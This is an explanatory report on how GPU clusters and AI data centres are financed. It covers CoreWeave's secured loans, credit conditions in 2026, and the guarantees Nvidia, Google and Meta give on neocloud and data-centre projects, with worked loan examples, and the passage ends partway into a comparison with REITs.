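The neocloud first sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. This company takes over the customer contract, buys the GPUs and gives lenders a claim on both. The neocloud normally still runs the machines. In May 2026, for example, CoreWeave borrowed through CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC to fund equipment for two customers.

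If a project financed with a non-recourse loan fails, the lenders can seize its GPUs and contract but can't pursue the parent company's other assets. CoreWeave (2026) calls its $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 non-recourse. Keeping the project separate from its parent also protects the lenders, because the parent's other creditors have no direct claim on the project's rent.

With a delayed draw term loan (DDTL), lenders commit to a maximum amount, and the borrower draws it in portions as equipment arrives. If the 10,000 GPUs came in four equal batches two months apart, the neocloud could draw $100 million for each. At 6% interest, this would save $6 million compared with borrowing $400 million on the first day, less any fee that lenders charge on the undrawn money. Lenders also have less money at risk if construction delays hold up the later batches.

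Once the customer accepts the machines, its rent typically goes into an account the lenders control. The project company pays its running costs first, because the GPUs can't earn rent without power. It then pays interest and principal, tops up any reserve the loan requires, and passes the rest to its parent. Loan agreements commonly block these payouts if the project's cash flow gets too low. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) listed about $1.1 billion of restricted cash at the end of March 2026, much of it probably in accounts of this kind.

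In the example, a $400 million loan at 6% costs about $95 million a year in interest and principal. That leaves $29 million a year for the neocloud, which put in $100 million of its own. Its return would be just under 14% a year even if the GPUs were worthless at the end.

### How large a loan the project can carry

The advance rate is the share of an asset's cost or value that a lender will lend, which is 80% in this example. Lenders set it partly using the debt service coverage ratio, which is the project's cash flow divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. For clusters with an Nvidia guarantee, Nishball and colleagues found that lenders look for a ratio of at least 1.3, particularly in the first few years. Lenders calculate this ratio on the guaranteed income, which usually gives an advance rate of 70% to 80%.

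With equal yearly payments, the largest loan is:

largest loan = yearly cash flow ÷ (required ratio × c)

Here c is the yearly payment per dollar borrowed, the same factor as in the formula for the required rent. For a five-year loan at 6%, it is 0.2374.

$124 million ÷ (1.3 × 0.2374) = $402 million

The table changes one term at a time.

| Term changed | Largest loan | Share of equipment cost | Neocloud's own money |
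|---|---|---|---|
| None (6%, five years, ratio of 1.3) | $402 million | 80% | $98 million |
| Required ratio of 1.5 | $348 million | 70% | $152 million |
| Interest rate of 10% | $362 million | 72% | $138 million |
| Interest rate of 15% | $320 million | 64% | $180 million |
| Three-year loan | $255 million | 51% | $245 million |

A higher interest rate makes a neocloud pay more on each dollar it borrows and reduces how much it can borrow. The length of the loan matters even more. If lenders insist on full repayment before the customer's contract ends, a three-year contract supports a loan for only about half the cost of the equipment, which is one reason neoclouds have preferred customers who sign five-year contracts.

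If a project's cash flow is 1.3 times its debt payments, cash flow can fall by 23% before the project misses a payment. Because running costs don't fall with rent, revenue can fall by only about 15%. One-year H100 rents fell by 43% between late 2023 and October 2025, enough to eliminate that margin for a project whose rents aren't fixed.

The result is similar for the more expensive GB300 under cautious assumptions. At an average rent of $2.36 an hour, which Nishball and colleagues use to illustrate a low Nvidia guarantee, a six-year loan at 6% could cover about $55,000, or 70%, of the GPU's $78,900 cost. At July's market rate of about $4.00, the ratio alone would allow a loan larger than the GPU's price. Lenders then also need to cap the advance rate so that the owner has some of its own money at risk.

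### Why the customer's credit sets the rate

The $8.5 billion loan supports a contract with Meta, and its fixed-rate portion costs CoreWeave about 5.9% a year. In July 2026 CoreWeave's five-year unsecured bonds, which give investors no claim on particular assets, yielded about 10%. The rates differed because lenders were relying on different sources of repayment.

Meta's own five-year bonds yielded about 5.0%, so the loan cost only 0.9 percentage points more. Nishball and colleagues attribute the difference to CoreWeave's execution risk, the chance that it fails to deliver the machines or keep them running, in which case Meta needn't pay. That risk may account for slightly less than the full difference, since investors probably also want a higher return for holding a loan that is harder to sell than a Meta bond.

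Moody's rated CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan A3 and DBRS rated it A (low), both investment grade. It was the first loan secured on AI computing equipment and a customer contract to get such a rating, according to *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026), published by Kirkland & Ellis, CoreWeave's law firm on the deal.

The gap between 5.9% and 10% somewhat overstates the effect of the customer's credit. Unsecured bondholders rely on CoreWeave's credit instead of Meta's, but they also have no GPUs to seize and are paid from whatever the project companies pass up to the parent. CoreWeave's other loans are a better comparison because they have a similar structure. Their rates are set as a margin over SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight.

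| CoreWeave's loan | Customers behind it | Moody's rating | Margin over SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion, March 2026 | Meta | A3 | 2.25 points |
| $3.1 billion, May 2026 | Two large companies below investment grade | Ba2 | 4.50 points |
| $2.6 billion, August 2026 | A mix of AI, financial and technology companies | Ba2 | 5.50 points |

The margin doubled between March and May, mostly because the customers were less creditworthy. On a fully drawn $3.1 billion loan, the extra 2.25 points cost about $70 million a year. When CoreWeave (2026) announced the May loan, it said strong demand had cut the margin by half a point during the sale. CoreWeave had paid a similar margin for less creditworthy customers the year before. In July 2025 it borrowed $2.6 billion to equip its OpenAI contract, and its results that autumn listed GPU loans at 4% and 4.25% over SOFR.

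The August loan has the same ratings as the May loan but costs about a percentage point more. It lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three. CoreWeave can renew those contracts or find new customers within limits set by the loan agreement, so its lenders are relying on the GPU rental market of 2029 to 2031 (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave reasonably presents this as a sign of confidence in long-term demand for GPUs, but the lenders seem to have charged about a point for the added risk. Some of the increase may instead reflect a tougher market in August.

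In the 10,000-GPU example, if the customer left after three years, the lender would still be owed $174 million on a five-year loan of $400 million, or $17,400 per GPU. A new customer would have to pay at least $1.78 an hour per GPU to cover the running costs and the loan payments. That is only 16% below the original rent, for chips that are three years older.

Lenders may have to take more of these risks for the market to keep growing. Nishball and colleagues forecast that AI debt will pass $7 trillion by 2029, and point out that hyperscalers can't support trillions of dollars of other companies' borrowing. Nvidia has started guaranteeing some neoclouds' income, which lets lenders rely on Nvidia's credit instead.

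### CoreWeave's third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave, which has financed a growing fleet this way, had revenue of $3.66 billion and operating income of $207 million in the third quarter of 2026, but its net interest expense was $846 million and it lost $709 million. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) takes these figures from the company's results release and reports that, in its quarterly filing, CoreWeave attributed the higher interest mainly to increased borrowing.

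| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.08 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Net interest | $536 million | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net interest as a share of revenue | 26% | 25% | 23% |
| Net loss | $740 million | $626 million | $709 million |
| Debt at the end of the quarter | $24.9 billion | $35.6 billion | $46.9 billion |

The second-quarter revenue, interest and loss come from Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026), and the final debt figure comes from Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026).

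CoreWeave's interest expense is 23% of its revenue, slightly less than at the start of 2026 and the same as in the third quarter of 2025. The share may not keep falling. The company's forecasts imply fourth-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion and interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion, again about 23%. Its debt also grew 88% from the end of March to the end of September, faster than its quarterly revenue, which grew 76%.

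Operating profit understates CoreWeave's ability to pay its lenders because it subtracts depreciation, which doesn't use cash. CoreWeave's first-quarter accounts show an operating loss of $144 million after $1,147 million of depreciation, so its cash earnings were about $1.0 billion. It paid $364 million of interest in cash that quarter and repaid $1,335 million of debt, which puts its company-wide coverage ratio at roughly 0.6, less than half of what lenders look for in a single project.

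CoreWeave's projects could still have been healthy, because the parent was paying for staff and for buildings that had yet to earn a full quarter's revenue, and some of the repayments may have been refinancing. The company's operating cash flow was actually $3.0 billion, because customers settled earlier bills and paid in advance while CoreWeave delayed paying some of its own bills. But the company as a whole relied on these timing effects and on new capital to repay old debt while it expanded.

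The argument for CoreWeave's model is that it pays down its GPU loans as customers pay. At the end of March, about 30% of its debt was due within a year. If it stopped expanding and its customers kept paying, revenue from their contracts would repay much of the secured debt while the chips still had some value. Unsecured bondholders have less protection because they depend on what is left after the project lenders are paid.

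When CoreWeave reported these results on 10 November, its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields". He also projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt over that period. The two statements are compatible because any new debt could be secured, or unsecured if yields fall.

The 10,000-GPU example shows why he would avoid unsecured bonds. A neocloud often borrows part of its own contribution at the parent level. Suppose it borrows the whole $100 million that way and repays it in equal annual payments over five years. At 9.675%, roughly the yield at which CoreWeave sold bonds in June, it would pay $26 million a year, which the $29 million left over from the project would cover. At 15%, it would pay almost $30 million a year and lose money on the contract even if the customer paid in full.

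CoreWeave still plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on capital projects in 2026. It raised about $4.2 billion in the third quarter from convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares, and set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to provide most of the money for 2027 (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

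### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Lending to AI companies slowed before CoreWeave's bonds fell. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $23 billion for global AI debt issuance in September, down from $113 billion in June. It also cites a Goldman Sachs count of $489 billion for the first nine months of the year, or about $54 billion a month. June was unusually busy, so comparing September with June exaggerates the slowdown, but September's issuance was still less than half the monthly average.

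On 14 October CoreWeave's bonds fell for a second day and their yield rose above 15%, while its shares dropped about 15.5%. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) found no single clear cause. A high inflation figure that morning had briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%, and rising government yields tend to lower the prices of other bonds.

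Interest rates can explain only part of the move. The average yield on bonds below investment grade was at an 18-month high of 8.41% that day, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026), but CoreWeave's yield was more than six points higher. It had been 9.675% at issue in June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), citing Reuters. Investors had become much more worried about CoreWeave in particular, or about companies like it.

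A CoreWeave bond that pays 9.675% and matures in mid-2032 yields 15% when its price falls to about 80% of face value. The investors who bought it in June bear that loss, while CoreWeave continues to pay 9.675%. CoreWeave pays the higher rate only if it sells new bonds or has to replace old ones. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked speculative borrowing that a company would have to refinance at "punishingly high rates".

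The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a chance of default above 60% within five years, according to a Bloomberg report that Rike and Buchanan cite. CoreWeave's bonds yielded about ten percentage points more than US government bonds. If investors expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, that gap compensates them for a default chance of roughly 57% over five years. Both figures overstate the chance investors actually expect, because investors also want to be paid for taking the risk, and prices can fall further when many holders sell at once. Even after allowing for these effects, prices implied a serious chance that CoreWeave would fail to repay. Intrator told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company.

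Banks also began trying to reduce their exposure. In early November the Dutch bank ING asked for bids on about a dozen data-centre loans worth roughly $500 million, according to the Chinese news agency Cailianshe. They included a $25 million share of a loan for a campus in New Mexico, part of the Stargate project of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Oracle had sent the campus's developer a force majeure notice, claiming that events beyond its control excused it from an obligation. Ehsan (2026) suggested in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that the bids, due on 19 November, could show whether lenders were losing confidence.

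By mid-November the French bank Société Générale was selling too, and the two banks were offering up to $800 million of debt, the newspaper Sing Tao Daily reports. The loans named in these reports are for data centres, which are backed by a building and a grid connection. Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes lenders also selling debt tied to chips, but names no such loan. The sales are better evidence of worry about construction and politics than of worry about GPUs losing value.

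The amounts are also small, since $800 million is less than 2% of what CoreWeave alone owes. A bank may sell sound loans because it has lent too much to one industry, so the prices buyers offer would be better evidence of the loans' quality than the bank's decision to sell.

JPMorgan and Citigroup have chosen a different method, a synthetic risk transfer, in which a bank keeps its loans but pays investors to bear part of any losses. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026) notes that this would give the banks room to lend more. Since they are willing to keep the loans, the banks seem to want to limit their AI lending rather than end it.

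Loans backed by strong customers were still available, but at higher interest rates. In November CoreWeave was planning another loan tied to customer contracts and expected it to get an investment-grade rating. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, Dina reports from Bloomberg. That is 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points above the fixed rate on the Meta loan in March, but about half the yield on the unsecured bonds. In the 10,000-GPU example, a rate of 7.25% would cut the largest loan from $402 million to $388 million. The neocloud would have to find another $14 million, which probably would not stop the project.

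### How scarce credit affects rents and owners

A cut in the advance rate, the share of a GPU's price that lenders will lend, would hurt owners more than a rise of about one percentage point in interest rates. An owner that can borrow 80% of the price of a $50,000 GPU needs $10,000 of its own money. If it can borrow only 50%, it needs $25,000. A neocloud with $1 billion of its own could then buy 40,000 GPUs instead of 100,000.

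Rents can rise when lenders fund a smaller share of the purchase price (the advance rate), partly because shareholders want a higher return than lenders. If shareholders want 20% a year and lenders want 6%, cutting the advance rate from 80% to 50% raises the average cost of capital from 8.8% to 13%. For an owner recovering the price of a $50,000 GPU over five years, that adds about 16 cents to the hourly rent it needs. The real increase would probably be smaller, because shares in a company with less debt are safer and shareholders may accept a lower return.

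The effect on supply is probably larger. Neoclouds that can't borrow buy fewer GPUs, so customers compete for the machines that are already running. Nvidia could still sell many of the chips to hyperscalers, which have more cash and borrow more cheaply. Total computing supply might therefore fall only a little, while start-ups that depend on neoclouds face a serious shortage.

Higher rents would not necessarily rescue the neoclouds. A company with five-year fixed-price contracts can't raise its prices, but it pays today's interest rate on whatever it borrows to fulfil them. CoreWeave is especially exposed because so much of its backlog is for machines it has yet to install. An owner with little debt and contracts expiring in 2027 would benefit much more from higher rents.

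A severe credit squeeze could temporarily lower GPU rents. When a neocloud defaults, its GPUs still work, and lenders that take them over would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle. New GPU purchases would also fall, but customers would notice that only months later.

Rents in late 2026 don't yet show which effect is stronger. Some began falling at about the same time as CoreWeave's bonds, but owners had ordered and financed most of the GPUs arriving then before credit tightened. In November, CoreWeave also raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion. Any shortage caused by tighter credit is more likely to appear in 2027, when neoclouds would have installed the GPUs they couldn't finance this autumn.

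## Guarantees from chip makers and large technology companies

A company with a weak credit rating can borrow more cheaply if a stronger company promises to cover some of its payments. The stronger company, or guarantor, may promise to pay a tenant's rent, to buy GPU-hours that a neocloud can't sell, or to make up the difference if a building has lost value when its tenant leaves. Google, Nvidia and Meta have given large guarantees of this kind, and each had a commercial reason to want the data centres it backed.

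### Google's guarantee of Fluidstack's rent

Few lenders would have financed the Lake Mariner buildings with only Fluidstack's promise to pay the rent. In August 2025 Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of the rent on the first two buildings, and raised the limit to $3.2 billion within days, when Fluidstack leased a third building. If Fluidstack defaults during the ten-year leases, TeraWulf can claim up to that limit from Google, which is slightly less than half of the total rent.

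The limit on Google's guarantees seems to follow construction costs more than rent. TeraWulf expected to spend $1.6 billion to $2 billion on the first two buildings, so a $1.8 billion guarantee would roughly repay a lender that had financed all the construction. At Abernathy, Google guaranteed $1.3 billion, which is only 14% of the 25 years of rent. But that is $7.7 million per megawatt, close to what TeraWulf expected to spend per megawatt on construction at Lake Mariner. TeraWulf's shareholders depend on the rest of the rent, which Google doesn't guarantee.

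In return for the Lake Mariner guarantees, Google received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) that would give it about 14% of TeraWulf. The guarantees may also help Google sell more chips. The Information reported in September 2025 that Fluidstack would host Google's own AI chips in New York, so the building Google was supporting would probably hold them.

A guarantee like this adds much less to the guarantor's reported liabilities than borrowing the same amount would. Under US accounting rules, a guarantor generally records the guarantee initially at fair value, roughly what an outsider would charge to take on the risk, and discloses the maximum payment separately. For example, if Google had a one-in-ten chance of having to pay half of the $3.2 billion, its expected cost would be $160 million.

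Nvidia guarantees some neoclouds' building leases too, and accounts for these guarantees as credit derivatives, which are contracts that insure against a default. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported that it could owe at most $3.5 billion on them and described their fair value as "not significant". That maximum falls as the neoclouds pay their rent over five to seven years. The neoclouds have placed $712 million in escrow, an account held by a third party. This money would cover the first losses, up to about a fifth of the maximum.

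### The $105 billion guarantee in Ohio

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments on a campus that SB Energy is developing in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI is the tenant, and the leases cover about 4,250 megawatts of IT load. After certain defaults by OpenAI, Nvidia has to pay only defined portions of the rent and power bills.

SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases and expects to finish the first between early 2028 and early 2029. Each phase has its own guarantee, which generally takes effect when the lease starts and shrinks over the lease's 20 years. The guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

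Spread evenly over 20 years, Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee comes to about $103 per kilowatt per month. The leases compared earlier average between $120 and $188, so the guarantee could cover more than half of a typical rent, although part of the guarantee is for power. Nvidia's filing ties the payments to OpenAI's defaults and to rent and power. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) instead describes the guarantee as a promise about the value of the buildings, but the filing is the better authority. The difference matters because a landlord with a rent guarantee can claim even if the building has kept its value.

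In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. At the price of the small GB300 orders described above, 4,250 megawatts of racks would cost roughly $175 billion. Nvidia would not receive all of that, and it will be selling newer chips by then, but the sales could easily exceed the guarantee. The condition also keeps out competing chips, including those OpenAI is designing with Broadcom. Nvidia has an option to support about 3,800 more megawatts at the site.

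### Nvidia's promise to buy unsold GPU-hours

In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an agreement with Nvidia worth an initial $6.3 billion. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any covered capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. Nvidia has since made similar promises to other neoclouds, and by July 2026 its "AI cloud agreements" came to $36 billion.

A neocloud with such an agreement buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to rent the capacity at prices agreed in advance. If another customer offers more, the neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia and rent to that customer. The agreement is in effect a put option, a right to sell at an agreed price. Nishball and colleagues report that the agreements typically last six years and that the guaranteed price changes over time.

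Nvidia's fee is a share of whatever the neocloud earns above the guaranteed price. Nishball and colleagues give an example in which a neocloud rents out a GB300 for $6.75 an hour in its first year, while Nvidia guarantees $3.68. The difference is $3.07. If Nvidia's share is 40%, it receives $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52:

neocloud's income = guaranteed price + (1 − Nvidia's share) × (rent − guaranteed price)

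$3.68 + 0.6 × $3.07 = $5.52

The table shows the same terms at lower rents. The last row assumes that Nvidia can resell the GPU-hours at the market price, or would otherwise have paid that price for computing it needed.

| Market rent per hour | Neocloud receives | Nvidia gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $5.52 | +$1.23 |
| $5.00 | $4.47 | +$0.53 |
| $3.68 | $3.68 | None |
| $2.50 | $3.68 | −$1.18 |

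The guarantee is expensive. In SemiAnalysis's model, a neocloud renting on one-year contracts earns 25.4% a year with the guarantee and 40.7% without it. A neocloud that already has a five-year contract with a hyperscaler therefore has no reason to buy one. But many neoclouds can't borrow enough without a guarantee, so they could realistically have only a much smaller cluster, or none.

If the neocloud finds no better customer, it can still repay its lenders, but its owners may lose money. In the earlier example of a low guarantee, averaging $2.36 an hour over six years, the owner of a $78,900 GB300 could borrow about $55,000 at 6% and would have to put in the other $23,900 itself.

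| Per GPU, average year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's payments | $20,700 |
| Building rent and electricity | −$6,100 |
| Loan payments | −$11,200 |
| Left for the owner | $3,400 |

Over six years the owner gets back about $20,300 of its $23,900, a loss of 15%, before paying for storage and staff. This fits SemiAnalysis's finding that owners in this position would earn a return of zero or slightly less. The lender gets all its money back with interest, provided the neocloud keeps the machines running. A real loan would need larger repayments early on, because the guaranteed price falls. If the price fell at a constant rate from $3.68, it would be about $1.35 by the sixth year.

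The neocloud therefore still has a strong reason to look for customers. A guaranteed price high enough to make the owners a profit would weaken that incentive, and Nvidia could end up renting machines that the neocloud had never seriously tried to rent to anyone else.

Nvidia lists the $36 billion among its future commitments, separately from its guarantees and its debt. The first $6 billion falls in the financial year that begins in early 2027, and the annual amount peaks at $8 billion the following year. The commitment shrinks whenever another customer uses the capacity or Nvidia uses it for its own research.

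Even with this guarantee, a neocloud may struggle to persuade a landlord to lease it a building. Nvidia has responded by guaranteeing leases and by signing some itself. Its July filing lists $20 billion of leases that have not yet started, with terms of about 15 years. Nvidia expects to pass these leases on to other companies, but will be the tenant if it can't.

### Meta's guarantee of a building's value

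Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor at Hyperion, its data-centre campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by Blue Owl and 20% by Meta. The venture planned to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. It raised most of the money by selling bonds that mature in 2049.

Meta committed to rent the campus for only four years at first, with options to extend. Investors would normally refuse to finance a $27 billion campus for more than 20 years on a four-year lease, so Meta also gave them a residual-value guarantee. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to pay the venture:

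payment = guaranteed value − value of the campus at that time, up to a cap

If Meta left when the guaranteed value was $20 billion and the campus was worth $12 billion, it would owe $8 billion. If the campus were worth $22 billion, Meta would owe nothing, because the owners could sell or re-lease it without a loss. Meta set the guarantee's cap high enough to protect the bondholders, and S&P rated the bonds A+, well within investment grade.

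Meta doesn't consolidate the joint venture, so the bonds don't appear on its balance sheet. US rules require a tenant to record as a liability only the rent for the period it is reasonably certain to stay and any amount it will probably have to pay under a residual-value guarantee. Meta judged that it was unlikely to have to pay, and disclosed the guarantee in the notes to its accounts.

The Wall Street Journal questioned this treatment in November 2025. Meta arguably should count decades of rent if it is almost certain to stay that long, and a payment under the guarantee looks more likely if it may well leave after four years. Meta's position could still be consistent, because it might leave while the campus is worth more than the guaranteed amount. But a purpose-built campus of that size has few possible tenants, and Meta would be most likely to leave when other companies also needed less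 computing.

Investors demanded a yield of about 6.6% on the bonds, roughly a percentage point more than on Meta's own long-term bonds. On $27 billion, the difference comes to about $270 million a year, which Meta ultimately pays through its rent in exchange for flexibility and a smaller reported debt.

### Nvidia's total exposure

As of 25 October 2026, Nvidia could owe at most $118 billion under its guarantees, up from $108.5 billion in its July-quarter filing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that up to $105 billion of this was still for the OpenAI campus. Guarantees for other partners must therefore have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in a few months.

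The $118 billion excludes both the promises to buy GPU-hours and the leases that Nvidia intends to pass on to others. The table gives the full total for July, the latest month for which all four amounts are available.

| Nvidia's commitment | Maximum, July-quarter filing |
|---|---|
| Ohio leases for OpenAI, signed in August | $105.0 billion |
| Neoclouds' building leases | $3.5 billion |
| Unsold GPU-hours | $36.0 billion |
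| Leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | $20.0 billion |
| Total | $164.5 billion |

The total matches a count by the technology news site The Information, which Parekh summarises. Nvidia had also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion in AI cloud companies. The Information's headline, *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, is a little misleading because almost two-thirds of the guarantees and commitments support a campus for OpenAI, an AI developer rather than a neocloud.

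Nvidia currently owes little of what it has guaranteed. Colette Kress, its finance chief and at the time also interim chief executive, explained the conditions in November. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, so Nvidia owes nothing under it if the project stalls before then. The headline figure may therefore overstate the protection for lenders who finance early construction.

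### The charge of circular finance

Critics call these arrangements circular because Nvidia is supporting demand for its own chips. A guarantee lets a neocloud borrow, and the neocloud spends much of the loan on Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia reports the sale when it delivers the chips, but any payment it owes under the guarantee might come years later. Nvidia's reported growth could therefore include sales to companies that will never find enough customers.

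The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is the usual precedent. By 2000 the equipment maker Lucent had committed about $8 billion to financing its customers, or roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Many of those customers failed, and Lucent lost money on the loans just as its sales collapsed. Nvidia's $118 billion in commitments is also about a quarter of its revenue at the current annual rate. But Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was, and most of its commitments are for future rent, whereas a lender hands over cash at the start.

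Nvidia replies that it is giving sound customers access to computing they can't finance alone. In its filing, it describes the cloud agreements as a way to serve start-ups, model builders, companies, research organisations and governments. According to Fortune (2026), Kress argued in August that the leading AI developers already have plenty of demand and that their growth is "limited by compute".

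Lenders' preference for highly rated customers partly supports this argument, because a start-up with plenty of cash but no credit rating may not be able to get a cluster on reasonable terms. Nishball and colleagues report that some neoclouds demanded the full price of a one-year contract in advance. A guarantee can solve this problem if the start-up is able to pay.

Nvidia also wants customers who won't replace its chips with their own. Customers other than the hyperscalers accounted for 45% of its data centre business in the July quarter (Estrada, 2026), and Nvidia (2026) told investors that neocloud capacity had driven their growth.

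The profit on each chip affects how much risk Nvidia is willing to take. Its gross margin is about 75%, so if Nvidia receives $50,000 of the GB300's installed cost, it makes about $37,500 at delivery. If it then bought all the GPU-hours for six years at $2.36 and resold them at $1.65, the loss would roughly cancel that profit. An independent insurer would have no such profit to offset its losses and would have to charge much more. Nvidia can afford to guarantee projects that an insurer would reject, which helps sound neoclouds but can also lead to overbuilding.

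### Whether final customers pay

The guarantee is mainly a substitute for a credit rating if businesses and consumers pay enough for AI to cover the rent, but the critics are right if the rent is paid with Nvidia's own money.

Current rents favour Nvidia. In early December, even the lowest of the four B200 indices, at $6.62 an hour, was far above the $3.68 in SemiAnalysis's example for the newer GB300. Customers are also spending large sums on AI. Anthropic had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter, most of it from businesses.

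The promises to buy GPU-hours are too small to explain most of Nvidia's sales. At an average of $2.36 an hour, $36 billion would rent about 290,000 GPUs for six years, or fewer if the guaranteed price were higher. Buying and installing that many GB300s would cost about $23 billion. Nvidia sold $47.5 billion of data-centre products to customers other than hyperscalers in the October quarter alone, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

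Nvidia's investments in AI developers are a more serious problem. Fortune puts those it has announced at nearly $50 billion. EconoTimes reports Kress's estimate that the leading developers will provide about 15% of data-centre revenue in 2026, which would be roughly $60 billion on Nvidia's latest forecast. The developers also spend the money on staff and other suppliers, and Nvidia's payments are spread over more than one year. Still, the two amounts are close enough that revenue from developers is weaker evidence of independent demand than revenue from a bank renting GPUs, for example.

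Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, but this is weak evidence that the projects are sound. The Ohio leases haven't started, and Nvidia's July filing showed no payments for unsold GPU-hours due before early 2027.

Customers are also showing early signs of financial pressure. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that token use is growing more slowly, while companies that rent GPUs to run models are earning less per token and paying more per hour for the GPUs. They can cope for a while if newer software or chips produce more tokens, but otherwise they will have to rent fewer GPUs or raise more money from investors.

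### When guarantees and sales fail together

Nvidia would probably have to pay on its guarantees while its sales were falling. If demand for AI computing dropped, neoclouds would exercise their right to sell GPU-hours to Nvidia, some tenants would default, and both groups would stop ordering chips. Data centres provided 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, so it has little other business to make up for the lost sales. Its stakes in AI companies would lose value too. Parekh puts Nvidia's whole share portfolio at nearly $100 billion.

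Google and Meta are better protected because most of their income comes from advertising. Google would lose some cloud revenue if Fluidstack failed in a weak AI market, but people would keep using its search engine. Meta might leave Hyperion when property values were low, but it could pay its guarantee from advertising revenue.

The payments would be spread over many years, though. Nvidia has promised to pay at most $8 billion for unsold GPU-hours in any one year. If the Ohio guarantee is spread evenly over 20 years, it adds about $5 billion a year once all nine phases are open. Other leases would bring the annual total to perhaps $15 billion. Nvidia had net income of $65.3 billion in the October quarter alone, so it could make these payments even if its profit fell by 90%.

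Lost sales would hurt Nvidia much more than its guarantees would. If customers other than hyperscalers halved their purchases, its annual revenue would fall by about $95 billion. It also has $390 billion of supply commitments, up from $279 billion in July, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these orders, but in a downturn the commitments could still cost it far more than the guarantees. Lenders with an Nvidia guarantee are therefore fairly safe, while Nvidia's shareholders would suffer from falling sales and guarantee payments at the same time.

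### Support that may not be there in a crisis

SemiAnalysis and The Information compare Nvidia to a central bank because it supplies credit support when ordinary lenders won't. Unlike a central bank, Nvidia has no duty to provide more support in a crisis. It must honour the guarantees it has signed, but it can refuse new ones when neoclouds need them most.

Nvidia may already have become more cautious. In October, neocloud shares and bonds fell, and CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN each lost 15% to 20% of their market value in a week, Parekh reports. By mid-November, the Wall Street Journal expected Kress to rein in Nvidia's financing, and reported that Jensen Huang had begun to pull back before he left as chief executive (Dina, 2026, *‘I don’t even need you guys’*). Kress had also reportedly cut the Ohio guarantee from a proposed $250 billion. She told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia was still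 willing to help finance customers but was looking hard at which ones. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) also reports that it would remain selective.

Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, so Kress's caution may not last. If it does, established neoclouds with hyperscaler contracts can still borrow against those contracts. A new neocloud that wants to serve start-ups on short contracts has few alternatives to Nvidia's programme, and the companies the programme was meant to help would lose access to computing first.

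## How far the business resembles a real-estate investment trust

Lenders need guarantees less when an asset is likely to outlast its tenant, as a warehouse or an office block usually does. Data centres can look like such property, so investors often compare the companies that rent them out with real-estate investment trusts (REITs), which own property and pass most of the income to shareholders. Digital Realty and Equinix, two of the largest data-centre landlords, are REITs. CoreWeave and the other large neoclouds are ordinary corporations, and US tax law would make it very hard for them to become REITs.

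### The tests a REIT has to pass

A REIT can deduct the dividends it pays from its taxable income, which an ordinary corporation can't do. On $100 million of taxable income, an ordinary corporation owes $21 million at the federal rate of 21%. A REIT that pays out $90 million owes $2.1 million, the tax on the remaining $10 million, and one that pays out everything owes nothing. A REIT's shareholders pay tax on the dividends instead.

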